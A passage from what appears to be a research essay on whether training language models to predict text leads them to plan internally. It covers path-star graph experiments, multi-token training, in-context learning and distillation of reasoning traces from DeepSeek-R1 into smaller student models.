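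dxu makes a related point with AlphaZero. Its network learned from searches that examined 800 positions per move, yet it also improves searches that examine many more. The judgements it learned evidently work as parts of a longer computation than any it trained on. dxu expects something similar for language models, which could learn local steps of reasoning from text and string them together. habryka agrees that this would follow if models had learned to reason over thousands of tokens, but doubts that they have.

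dxu and habryka come closest to agreeing about a network trained on text written by a superintelligence. dxu thinks the network would almost certainly need something like search within a single pass to have any chance of imitating such text. habryka agrees, and adds that it would have to develop this ability before its imitations became convincing. This is premise 2 applied to an extreme generator. If each sentence depended on a million sequential steps that left no trace in the text, a network of ordinary depth could not carry out that many steps, and its predictions would stay poor.

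The network picks a rhyme at the newline, so its computation at one token can concern later tokens too. Ordinary prediction training can reward looking ahead, because the loss on "like" is lower if the network has already guessed "rabbit". But it doesn't reward choosing "like" to make a good rhyme easier to write later. The network has to learn that kind of planning by copying writers who did it or from some other training.

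### Where the limit leaves the argument

Premises 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together. A network can easily search for the answer to a small problem in one pass, but a table or a few rules will often work as well. If the problem is large and requires a long chain of steps, shortcuts fail, but the search no longer fits into one pass. The network's loss then stays above the threshold, and Kulveit's point about limited predictors suggests that training may improve its predictions of something else.

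The argument works best for problems between these extremes, where no shortcut is accurate enough but the search is shallow or can run in parallel. Looking a few moves ahead in chess or choosing the end of a sentence before starting it might qualify. The range of such problems should widen as networks get deeper. But if a planner takes 1,000 steps and there is no shorter route to the answer, a 100-layer network can't follow the whole procedure in a single pass, however long it trains.

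If the training text includes the planner's steps, the network can learn to predict each step from the ones before it, which may take only a few layers. A 1,000-step search then becomes 1,000 small problems, so the network could carry out a search far too long for one pass without a hidden planner. Someone could follow that search by reading the written steps, provided that those steps produced the answer. That isn't guaranteed, since networks in *Beyond Semantics* wrote invalid search logs and still solved their mazes.

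## Whether training finds the planner

Premise 4 is that training produces a network that plans. Training could fail to find a search procedure even if the network has enough layers to run one and running it would lower the loss. Gradient descent changes a network's internal numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss on recent examples, so it tends to find a computation if partial versions of it already improve the predictions.

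When a network fails to plan, it's usually hard to tell whether it lacked the capacity or training didn't find the right weights. We can tell in the experiments on one small puzzle, because the same network solves the puzzle after slightly different training.

### A path that gives itself away

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the path-star task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The task uses a graph in which several paths, or arms, lead out from a central node and never branch or meet. The network gets a shuffled list of the graph's links, then the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

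Suppose the centre is 7 and the two arms are 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 1 → 8. The input lists the six links in random order, perhaps 9→4, 7→5, 1→8, 3→9, 7→3, 5→1, then gives 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 5, and working backwards from 8 makes it easy. Only 1 leads to 8, and only 5 leads to 1, so the first step must be to 5.

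In ordinary training, however, the network sees the correct path so far each time it predicts the next node. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

| Node to predict | Correct nodes in the input | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | none, since 7 leads to both 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 7, 5 | find the link that starts at 5 |
| 8 | 7, 5, 1 | find the link that starts at 1 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The rule always works during training, and networks learn it quickly. Once they have, the loss is zero on every node except node 5, where a network that guesses between the two arms has a loss of 1 bit.

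Premise 1 still holds, because choosing the right arm would remove that last bit. But a partial solution doesn't reduce the loss. A network that traces one step back from the goal can find that the path goes through 1, but it still can't determine whether to begin with 3 or 5. On a longer arm, it would have to combine many backward steps correctly before its first prediction improved. If it had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one combination in 10,000 might help. The loss is as flat as in Christiano's encrypted game, even though this puzzle is easy.

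Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models: a small transformer, a version of GPT-2 already pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. All three chose the correct arm about as often as random guessing would. The table shows the percentage of test graphs that GPT-2 solved.

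| Arms | Nodes per path | Chance | Ordinary training | Trained on first choice only | Path written backwards | Correct nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

To check that the networks relied on the simple rule, the researchers started them on a randomly chosen arm. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

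The last column shows that the network can find the first node in one pass, whereas success with the path written backwards doesn't, because every step there is a simple look-up. In the last column's version, the input had blanks in place of the correct earlier nodes, so the network couldn't look up the next link. To predict 1 without seeing 5, it had to step back from the goal. Doing so lowers the loss immediately, and once the network can find 1, finding 5 takes only one more step. GPT-2 did learn the later nodes of a path before the earlier ones. But training with blanks failed on the largest graphs, and it worked for the small transformer only on the simplest.

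Once the network learns the easy rule, the later nodes no longer provide the training signal that would have taught it to work backwards. The column for the first choice alone shows that training on only that choice fails too, which suggests that the rule doesn't do its harm by leading the network into a bad setting from which it can't recover.

This problem is different from the accumulation of errors, a common complaint about language models. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, it has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Such a model may have learned a good plan and made mistakes only in carrying it out. The networks in the path-star task instead choose the wrong arm at the start and then follow it accurately, even on paths of 40 nodes.

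Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him, and a later chapter reveals that the friend was a double agent. The novelist had to think of the revelation before writing the betrayal. By the time a network predicts the revelation, it has already read about the betrayal, so it can learn to explain earlier events without learning to prepare for later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from the same failure.

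### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund reported in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that networks can avoid this failure in some altered settings and learn the task with teacher forcing. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he found several more such settings. His small networks still failed on the original task after 100 million freshly generated examples, even on graphs with only nine nodes. But they could learn small graphs if he hid some of the correct earlier nodes, mixed arms of different lengths, or sometimes named a node partway along an arm as the target.

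Frydenlund argues that each change breaks the task into smaller ones. If the target is two steps from the centre, a single step back is enough to choose the arm. Once a network has learned this, a target three steps away requires only one more step back. So the network can learn the steps one at a time, even if the easy rule is still available. But none of these changes worked well on larger graphs, and Frydenlund doesn't know why.

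He also argues that planning isn't the hard part. In one experiment, the networks had to start by listing the first node of every arm with its last node. This required following each arm to its end, but not choosing between arms. The networks learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to sort them, but not which ones to pair, and solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund seems right that the failure isn't specific to choosing between plans. But a planner has to work out where its options lead before it can compare them, so the failure is still a problem for premise 4.

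Nagarajan answered some of these points in an *FAQ* about the original paper. He agrees that the striking failure depends on arms that don't branch, whereas language does, and he expects networks to solve the task if they train on graphs of varying complexity. He still claims that next-token training may waste information already in the data, even when it eventually succeeds.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens, but tested them using only their next-token predictions. On a star graph with two arms and five nodes per path, networks trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were given. Training to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. Both networks had the same layers and produced their answers in the same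 way, so the difference came from the training objective. For this task, premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false if the objective is next-token prediction.

They worked out why in a simplified network with two layers, using arms with only one node between the centre and the goal. The extra prediction depends on the first layer alone and requires it to identify the goal. The first layer can therefore learn its part separately, and the second layer only has to find the node that leads to the goal. With ordinary training, the two layers have to learn their parts together from a single signal. A standard network with eight layers showed a similar pattern.

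Huang and colleagues then replaced the star with a tree that branches at every step, so the previous correct node no longer reveals the next one. Ordinary training began to work on the tree and improved with more data and larger networks, though it usually still did worse than multi-token training. Most text is probably more like the tree than the star. For example, a chess player's last move rarely determines the next one by a rule as simple as looking up a link.

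They also tested two puzzles in which the whole solution has to fit together, and the benefit of multi-token training differed greatly between them. In Countdown, the task is to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models with ordinary next-token training solved 60.3% of these puzzles, and models trained on seven tokens at once solved 64.9%. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Models with next-token training solved 10.4% of these, compared with 87.5% for multi-token training.

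This gives some support to the view that prediction leads to planning, since predicting seven tokens is still prediction. Developers have used multi-token training in large models too, including DeepSeek-V3. But *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three methods of this kind made next-token predictions of stories significantly worse. It proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state instead, which didn't have this effect.

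Another solution is to change the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later stretch of the correct path before the path begins, as a subgoal. After ordinary training on such data, a network could solve star graphs with two arms and a path length of ten by first writing its own subgoal. The plan is then visible in the output.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) argues that the problem also affects more open-ended writing. In one of its tasks, the network must write two siblings followed by their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. But during training, the network predicts the second sibling from the first, so it can learn which siblings go together without learning to choose a parent in advance.

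The rhyming experiments suggest that such clues don't always prevent a network from planning ahead. Each word in a line of verse narrows down the last word, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku often selects a rhyme before writing the line. The model may have learned to do this from training other than prediction, but its planning shows that the path-star result doesn't apply to every text with a hidden plan.

### When the map never changes

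Each example in the path-star task has a new graph, which the network has to read from its input. Predicting the route-finder's output is easier because every trip uses the same streets, so the network can learn the map during training.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a single very large star-shaped graph. Some training examples gave a node and asked for a neighbouring one, until the network had learned every link. Others gave the last node of an arm and asked for the first. The researchers left a quarter of the arms out of the second kind, so the network had seen each link of those arms separately but never a whole path.

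Networks trained this way found the first node on many unseen arms, and in some cases on all of them. The largest graphs had 50,000 nodes, and some arms were ten steps long. The path-finding examples omitted every later node, so the network couldn't learn the path one step at a time. Networks fail at this same isolated choice when the graph is in the input.

The networks seem to have succeeded without following the links back. A network represents each node by a list of numbers, and training had given nodes on the same arm similar lists. To find the first node, the network can pick the neighbour of the centre whose list best matches the goal's. This one comparison replaces up to ten backward steps. In a related test, networks failed when the researchers fixed the lists in advance so that training couldn't change them.

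The similar lists appeared even when the networks trained only on single links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues find this puzzling, because a table of links would fit that data equally well and training can find one much faster. On a tiny graph, a network needed two training steps to learn such a table and about 100 to arrange the nodes by arm.

This resembles the "goal compass" in the Manhattan network, which tracks the direction of the destination. In both cases, training produced a network that predicts paths well, probably without searching. Training is therefore more likely to succeed with a fixed map, but that success is weaker evidence of planning. Changing the map for each problem rules out this shortcut but also brings back the conditions in which training failed.

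### Showing the network each step

Training data can also include the search itself. Lehnert and colleagues added A* logs to their maze data, which made the sequences 10 to 100 times longer. With the deterministic version of A*, the networks trained on logs still reproduced the entire search and solution with no wrong tokens in more than 90% of the test mazes. Many of these outputs were thousands of tokens long.

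With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the networks trained only on solutions did much worse than those trained on logs. With the largest training sets, they only matched the weakest of the networks trained on logs. Their performance also fell faster as the mazes grew. The test mazes weren't in the training data but were of the same kinds, so we can infer little about how either group of networks would handle an entirely new sort of problem.

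The path-star task helps to explain the difference. When a network writes only the solution, its first token has to reflect the result of the whole search. When it also writes a log of the search, teacher forcing helps because the correct earlier tokens contain the results of steps the network can learn to take itself, whereas in the path-star task they contain the result of a choice it never learned to make.

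The contrast is less dramatic in Sokoban. A network with 757 million parameters trained only on solutions solved 92.2% of the puzzles optimally, and one with 175 million parameters trained on logs solved 93.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The logs helped, since a much smaller network did about as well, but the network trained only on solutions still solved most puzzles. Lehnert and colleagues didn't look inside these networks, so that network could be using search, a collection of patterns, or both.

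The researchers then trained one of the log-writing networks further to produce Searchformer. The network generated 32 attempts at each training puzzle, and the researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the existing example. They trained the network on these attempts and repeated the process. After three rounds, it solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, with logs averaging 26.8% shorter than those of A*. This improves on A*, but it isn't evidence that prediction alone leads to better planning, because the researchers selected the attempts by their results.

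Yang and colleagues had tried a related method, procedure cloning, in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022). They trained networks to predict the intermediate results of an expert's procedure, such as a search, before predicting its action. These networks performed better in unfamiliar environments, including new mazes, than networks trained to copy only the actions. Lehnert and colleagues say their own method differs because it also teaches the network to write out failed attempts.

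Together these experiments are good evidence that visible steps reduce the data a network needs and help it generalize. They don't establish that the network uses the steps as the planner did. The mismatched logs in *Beyond Semantics* raised accuracy as much as the correct ones, so part of the benefit may come from the extra passes through the network before the answer.

### Predicting a system that learns

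Laskin and colleagues took the idea further in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) by using a learning algorithm as the generator. A reinforcement learner tries a task many times and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. They recorded this process on many related tasks, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled performance, and then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it.

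In one task, an agent in a dark room observes its own position but not the location of a goal, which it has to find by trial and error. When placed in rooms with new goals, with its parameters fixed, the trained transformer explored, found the goal, and did better on later attempts. A transformer trained only on the behaviour of learners that had already mastered their tasks didn't improve this way. The history also had to cover several attempts, because a single attempt contains little evidence of improvement.

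This fits the argument quite well, since knowing what a learner has found out so far helps to predict what it will do next, and the transformer learned to use this information itself. But it didn't necessarily learn the learner's algorithm. In the dark room, a network could improve by exploring until it receives a reward and then returning to the same place, without anything like the reinforcement learner's gradual parameter updates. In fact, the transformer sometimes learned new tasks in fewer attempts than the algorithm it had trained on.

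Von Oswald and colleagues found a closer match to a known algorithm in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). The network had to infer a hidden linear rule from pairs of numbers, and the rule changed with each sequence so that the network couldn't memorize the answer.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = wx. Gradient descent can estimate w by starting at zero and repeatedly reducing the squared error on the pairs, ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)². If the step size is η, the first step gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

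ŷ = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention layer can compute this directly. Attention compares the current token with earlier ones and combines information from them according to the result. In this case, the layer multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the product to weight the corresponding earlier output, and adds up the weighted outputs. A network with more layers can take more steps. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the step size is 0.1, the estimate of w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the true value of 2.

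Von Oswald and colleagues showed that such a layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, and that training often led to networks that closely matched this construction. This is direct evidence that training a network to predict can produce an optimizer inside it. It also suggests why training succeeds here but not on the star. Each step of gradient descent improves the prediction, so training can reinforce every part of the procedure as it develops.

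It's unclear how far this applies to large language models. The closest matches came from networks with simplified attention that were trained only on these problems, whereas ordinary text rarely contains clean examples of a single linear rule. A language model may need many methods for different kinds of text, and finding gradient descent in one small network isn't enough to predict which of them it will learn.

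The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that imitation can reproduce the kind of learning people do over weeks or years. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he points out that a transformer's parameters stay fixed after training. To imitate a system that changes its own parameters over millions of steps, it can use only its temporary internal activity.

In the discussion of the post, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it several linear algebra textbooks as input and asking it to develop the subject further. He predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, but the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up these ideas. Taking notes wouldn't help, he argues, because the model would have to make sense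 of them on the next pass with the same parameters. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week may be clear in the fourth.

One commenter replied that a model could write notes suited to its own way of reading. If it found a useful way to think about matrices, it could write an explanation that its early layers could process quickly, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. Reinforcement learning might teach it to do this. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at it, and that training on prediction might not produce the necessary mechanisms. Byrnes answered that an explanation is still just text, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

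Nobody has done the experiment. Algorithm Distillation shows that a network with fixed parameters can imitate some learning, but the new facts in those tasks were simple, such as the location of a goal, and the network could already represent them. Byrnes's argument concerns concepts that build on other new concepts, and he thinks these are far outside what a trained model can consider. This is mostly a doubt about premise 3, since it depends on how much a network can work out in one pass and carry forward in its notes. Even if the commenter is right about that, premise 4 remains a problem, because most human text contains the results of learning and few of the steps.

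### Chess games and finished proofs

For a human planner's output, how likely training is to find the planning depends on how the text presents it. Chess games are fairly favourable. The earlier moves are visible but don't usually reveal the next one. In some positions, the right move wins a piece at once, while in others it prepares a threat two or five moves later. A network that learns to look one move ahead should predict some moves better, and it can then improve further by looking two moves ahead. Training could build up a search in this way, unless a pattern predicts the same moves with less computation.

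Finished mathematical proofs are less favourable for learning to plan. Suppose a mathematician spends a month finding an unusual function, then publishes a proof that starts by defining it. As with the physics professor's answer, a network can learn to follow the proof without learning to find the function. Easier proofs might teach it to make simpler choices of this kind, and then harder ones. But if no easier choices lead up to this one, the network may not learn to make it, as in a star graph with one difficult node.

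The network's average loss might barely show the problem. If its loss on the defining line is 30 bits higher than a perfect predictor's, and the proof has 3,000 tokens, that adds only 0.01 bits per token to the average. When the network writes its own proof, it might begin with an arbitrary function and continue fluently from there.

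## What the argument predicts for distilled language models

Unlike a published proof, which leaves out the month of searching behind it, a reasoning model's output includes much of the search that led to its answer. Developers can train another model to predict that output. The four premises imply different things for this student model depending on how much of the teacher model's reasoning its training data includes.

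### Thinking through the text

Paul Christiano asked, in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, whether a model thinks in order to predict human text or thinks by predicting it. Suppose a model has to complete "17 × 24 =". It might work out 408 internally and then predict it. Or it might predict the steps a careful pupil would write, which are that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. In the second case, each step follows easily from the ones before, and the model gets the right answer for the same reason the pupil does.

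His test was to compare a model's direct forecast of a news story with its prediction of a person reasoning about the story step by step. He expected each to do better in some ways. A model has absorbed a lot about news stories that people don't know, which helps the direct answer. But he thought imitating human steps was generally the most useful way to apply models to economically valuable tasks. In the limit, he expected a smart enough model to gain almost nothing from copying people's steps, apart from a little extra computation. He also expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so which method works better would remain an empirical question.

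In distillation, the student predicts a teacher model instead of a person. We can compare the student's accuracy when it answers immediately with its accuracy when it writes a reasoning trace first. Any improvement could come from the extra forward passes, though, since writing any text provides them. If the content of the steps matters, training a student on wrong or irrelevant steps should lower its accuracy.

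### What each kind of student should learn

Let x be a problem, t the teacher's trace and a its answer. If q is the probability that the student assigns, a student trained on full traces has the loss

log 1/q(t | x) + log 1/q(a | x, t)

and a student trained only on answers has the loss

log 1/q(a | x)

Every answer on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student model that guesses blindly has a loss of about 10 bits on the answer. A student that has the full trace in its input can usually read the answer off the last few lines, which reduces that loss to almost zero. Nearly everything the student has to learn is in the trace, spread over thousands of tokens.

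The teacher produced each of those tokens in one forward pass from the text so far. An ordinary transformer carries nothing from one pass to the next that it couldn't recompute from that text. So the student never has to do the work of more than one teacher pass in a single pass of its own. If it has the same architecture as the teacher, the teacher's parameters would bring its shortfall to zero, so premise 3 doesn't prevent it from matching the teacher.

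The argument therefore predicts that this student will become good at taking the next step. The student may also learn any short look-ahead that the teacher does within a pass, such as choosing a rhyme. But the loss does not reward it for carrying out the whole search without writing out the steps.

A student trained only on answers, by contrast, can't write out its reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 366 competition problems. A student that has to answer immediately gets a single pass, and its whole loss depends on that pass. Training therefore pushes it hardest to plan internally, though it has the least computation to do so. We should expect it to do well on problems where a pattern gives the answer, and badly on those where the teacher needed its long trace. If it did well on the second kind too, that would be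 strong evidence that prediction can produce a hidden planner.

A student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to match even one of the teacher's forward passes. It can still lower its loss by learning the easiest tokens in a trace, such as stock phrases and routine algebra. We should therefore expect it to reproduce the teacher's style more often than it solves the problems the teacher can solve.

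Testing on unfamiliar problems should help separate these possibilities. A student that has learned the steps should solve problems that combine them in new ways but fail on problems that require a step it never learned. A student that has learned only what reasoning traces look like should fail on both kinds of problem, while still writing fluent reasoning.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the best-known test of how much a student can gain from traces. DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used further rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning to produce R1, which scored 79.8%.

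DeepSeek then collected 800,000 examples generated with R1 and trained smaller open models to predict them, without any reinforcement learning at this stage. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved on its first attempt. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

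| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

On every test, the 32-billion-parameter student beat the model trained by reinforcement learning. Learning to predict a good reasoner's text can evidently teach a model more than long trial and error. This fits what the maze and star-graph experiments suggested about premise 4, since a reasoning trace breaks one hard discovery into thousands of small predictions.

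Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning seems to have been largest for small models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning failed to improve a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model worked, but reached only 22.3%, compared with 55.5% for the distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek chose a mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model so that it couldn't have learned from reasoning traces. So a small model can find useful strategies without a teacher, though much less effectively than it can copy them.

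Reinforcement learning produced the traces used for distillation, so this comparison doesn't pit prediction against planning. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison also depends on one training run, and a better training recipe might have narrowed the gap.

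The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science and programming. Competition mathematics may suit a model that has learned good steps but knows few facts.

All of these scores come from students that wrote out their reasoning. The scores support the prediction that a student will acquire skill from full traces, but they don't show whether it can plan silently. Testing that would require having the same students answer without writing any reasoning first.

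### How much a few thousand traces can add

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) needed far fewer examples. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 of R1's traces, and the number of AIME 2024 problems the model solved rose from 5 to 17 out of 30. Changing fewer than 5% of the parameters gave similar results.

So little training seems unlikely to have created the ability to reason. The researchers also gave the original model many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On a set of olympiad problems, the trained student did about as well with one attempt as the original did with 2 to 16. The original could already find many of the solutions, but not reliably. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it improved very little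 after training on the traces.

The traces probably taught the larger model to check its work and try again, using steps it had mostly learned before. This improvement matches the argument's prediction of skill at the steps. But it is weak evidence about whether training a network to predict can give it planning ability it lacks, because the original model had already been through pretraining and instruction training.

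### Damaging the traces

Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the training data in several ways to find out what a student model learns from a trace. They started with 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained a fresh copy of the 32-billion-parameter model on each version of the data. The table gives each copy's average score on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
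|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Every step replaced by one from another trace | 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its individual steps. Differences of two or three points may be chance, since one AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points. But shuffling or replacing the steps removed most or all of the benefit.

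The result for digits is what we'd expect from a good predictor of the training text. If a fraction c of the digits are random, the correct digit appears with probability 1 − 0.9c and each wrong digit with probability 0.1c. At 70%, these are 0.37 and 0.07, so a student that can already do arithmetic can still lower its loss by working out the right digit, which remains its most likely output. At 100%, every digit is equally likely, and training pushes the student to ignore arithmetic altogether, which fits the collapse to 2.7. Traces with wrong answers may be useful for a reason similar to the 70% case, because most of their steps could still be sound.

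The model trained on shuffled steps also learned what its data contained. More than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. Its individual steps were plausible but didn't add up to a solution. This supports the view that a language model reasons through the text it writes, because most of the gain disappears when the steps no longer follow from one another.

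The maze experiment's results with mismatched logs are evidence for the opposite conclusion. Networks trained with search logs from the wrong mazes solved slightly more mazes than networks trained with the correct logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues varied the proportion of mismatched logs in a smaller training set, accuracy fell when a few were mismatched but recovered as the proportion approached 100%. They suggest that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning. A network that usually sees a correct log may learn to rely on it and do worse when it is wrong, while one that always sees an irrelevant log learns to solve the maze without it.

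The two studies' results may be compatible. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole logs, so each log was still a coherent search of some maze. Li, Cao and colleagues mixed steps from many traces, so that no step followed from the last. A student might benefit from coherent text that has nothing to do with the problem, but not from incoherent text.

But the maze result still contradicts the simplest version of the prediction, that the student succeeds by carrying out the teacher's steps. An irrelevant log gives the network more parallel computation, but it can't carry intermediate results about the present maze from one forward pass to the next, so it doesn't lengthen the chain of steps. The network must therefore choose the first move of a correct route within its fixed number of layers. It may do this through a shallow search or a shortcut for mazes of this kind, and we can't determine which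 from accuracy alone.

Reinforcement learning didn't bring these networks closer to A* either. Valmeekam and colleagues further trained a network that had learned from correct A* logs for mazes with randomly placed walls, using a reward that depended on the solution. On new mazes of that kind, the network's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

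*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that correct intermediate text is strongly linked to a correct answer, or even causes it. That criticism is well supported for small networks trained on mazes, but it doesn't apply to every language model, since the students in the shuffling experiment clearly depended on steps that fit together. The answer to Christiano's question may differ between students, even when they all write long traces.

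### Students that see only answers or summaries

Li, Cao and colleagues also tried deleting every reasoning step and keeping only the final write-up, which still explained the solution step by step. The student trained on these write-ups averaged 49.5, below the original model's 54.2. They separately trained the same model on ordinary short solutions from a public dataset. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, and it solved 4 AIME problems instead of 5.

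A student model trained on short solutions can learn to state a method without learning how to find one, much like someone who reads a published proof. On AIME problems, the student trained on short solutions averaged 687 tokens, while one trained on full traces averaged 15,902. Any pressure to search internally didn't make up for the reasoning text missing from the short solutions.

These results are consistent with the prediction that such students have little room to plan, but they are a weak test of whether the pressure could ever produce a hidden planner. A few thousand examples can change a model's style much more easily than they can teach it a new search procedure. The drop below the original model suggests that the training mostly taught the student to write less. A proper test would train a student on millions of problems with only the answers, then examine its internals as well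 as its score.

These studies don't test the prediction about hidden planning in language models trained only on answers. The chess networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations come closer to a test because they had billions of examples, and they remained much weaker than Stockfish. The maze networks trained only on solutions did badly, possibly because they had too little room for the computation, but half a million examples may also have been too few.

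Much of the early work on distilling chatbots used finished answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined attempts to copy models such as ChatGPT by training an open model on their replies. Users could see what ChatGPT wrote but not its training data or the probabilities it gave to each token. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were well-known models trained this way, and their makers reported considerable success. According to *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), the Gudibande study found that imitation helped, but that the imitating models still lagged in factual accuracy and problem solving.

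That pessimism no longer holds for mathematics and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scores within about seven points of its teacher on the AIME and well above GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench. Students now train on long reasoning traces instead of finished replies, and they also start from much better models, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed. The older worry about facts may still apply. Training on traces can help a student use facts it has already learned, but if a trace relies on a fact the student never learned, the student may have to guess.

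### When the student is much smaller

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. For each student, they compared training on long traces with reflection and backtracking from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The table shows the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

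| Student's parameters | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The larger students performed better after training on long traces than on short solutions, while the smaller ones performed worse. Among Llama students, the same reversal occurred between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The two or three smallest students also tended to do at least as well with a weaker 3-billion-parameter teacher as with a 72-billion-parameter one.

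This is roughly what the argument predicts, but the student's size isn't the only factor. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than a general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions also raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

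The amount of training matters too. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on MATH-500 after training on 800,000 examples, while the 3-billion-parameter student here scored 56.2% on a similar test after long-trace training. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it makes it hard to argue that small models can't learn from long reasoning. The crossover at 3 billion parameters is probably specific to training on a few thousand examples.

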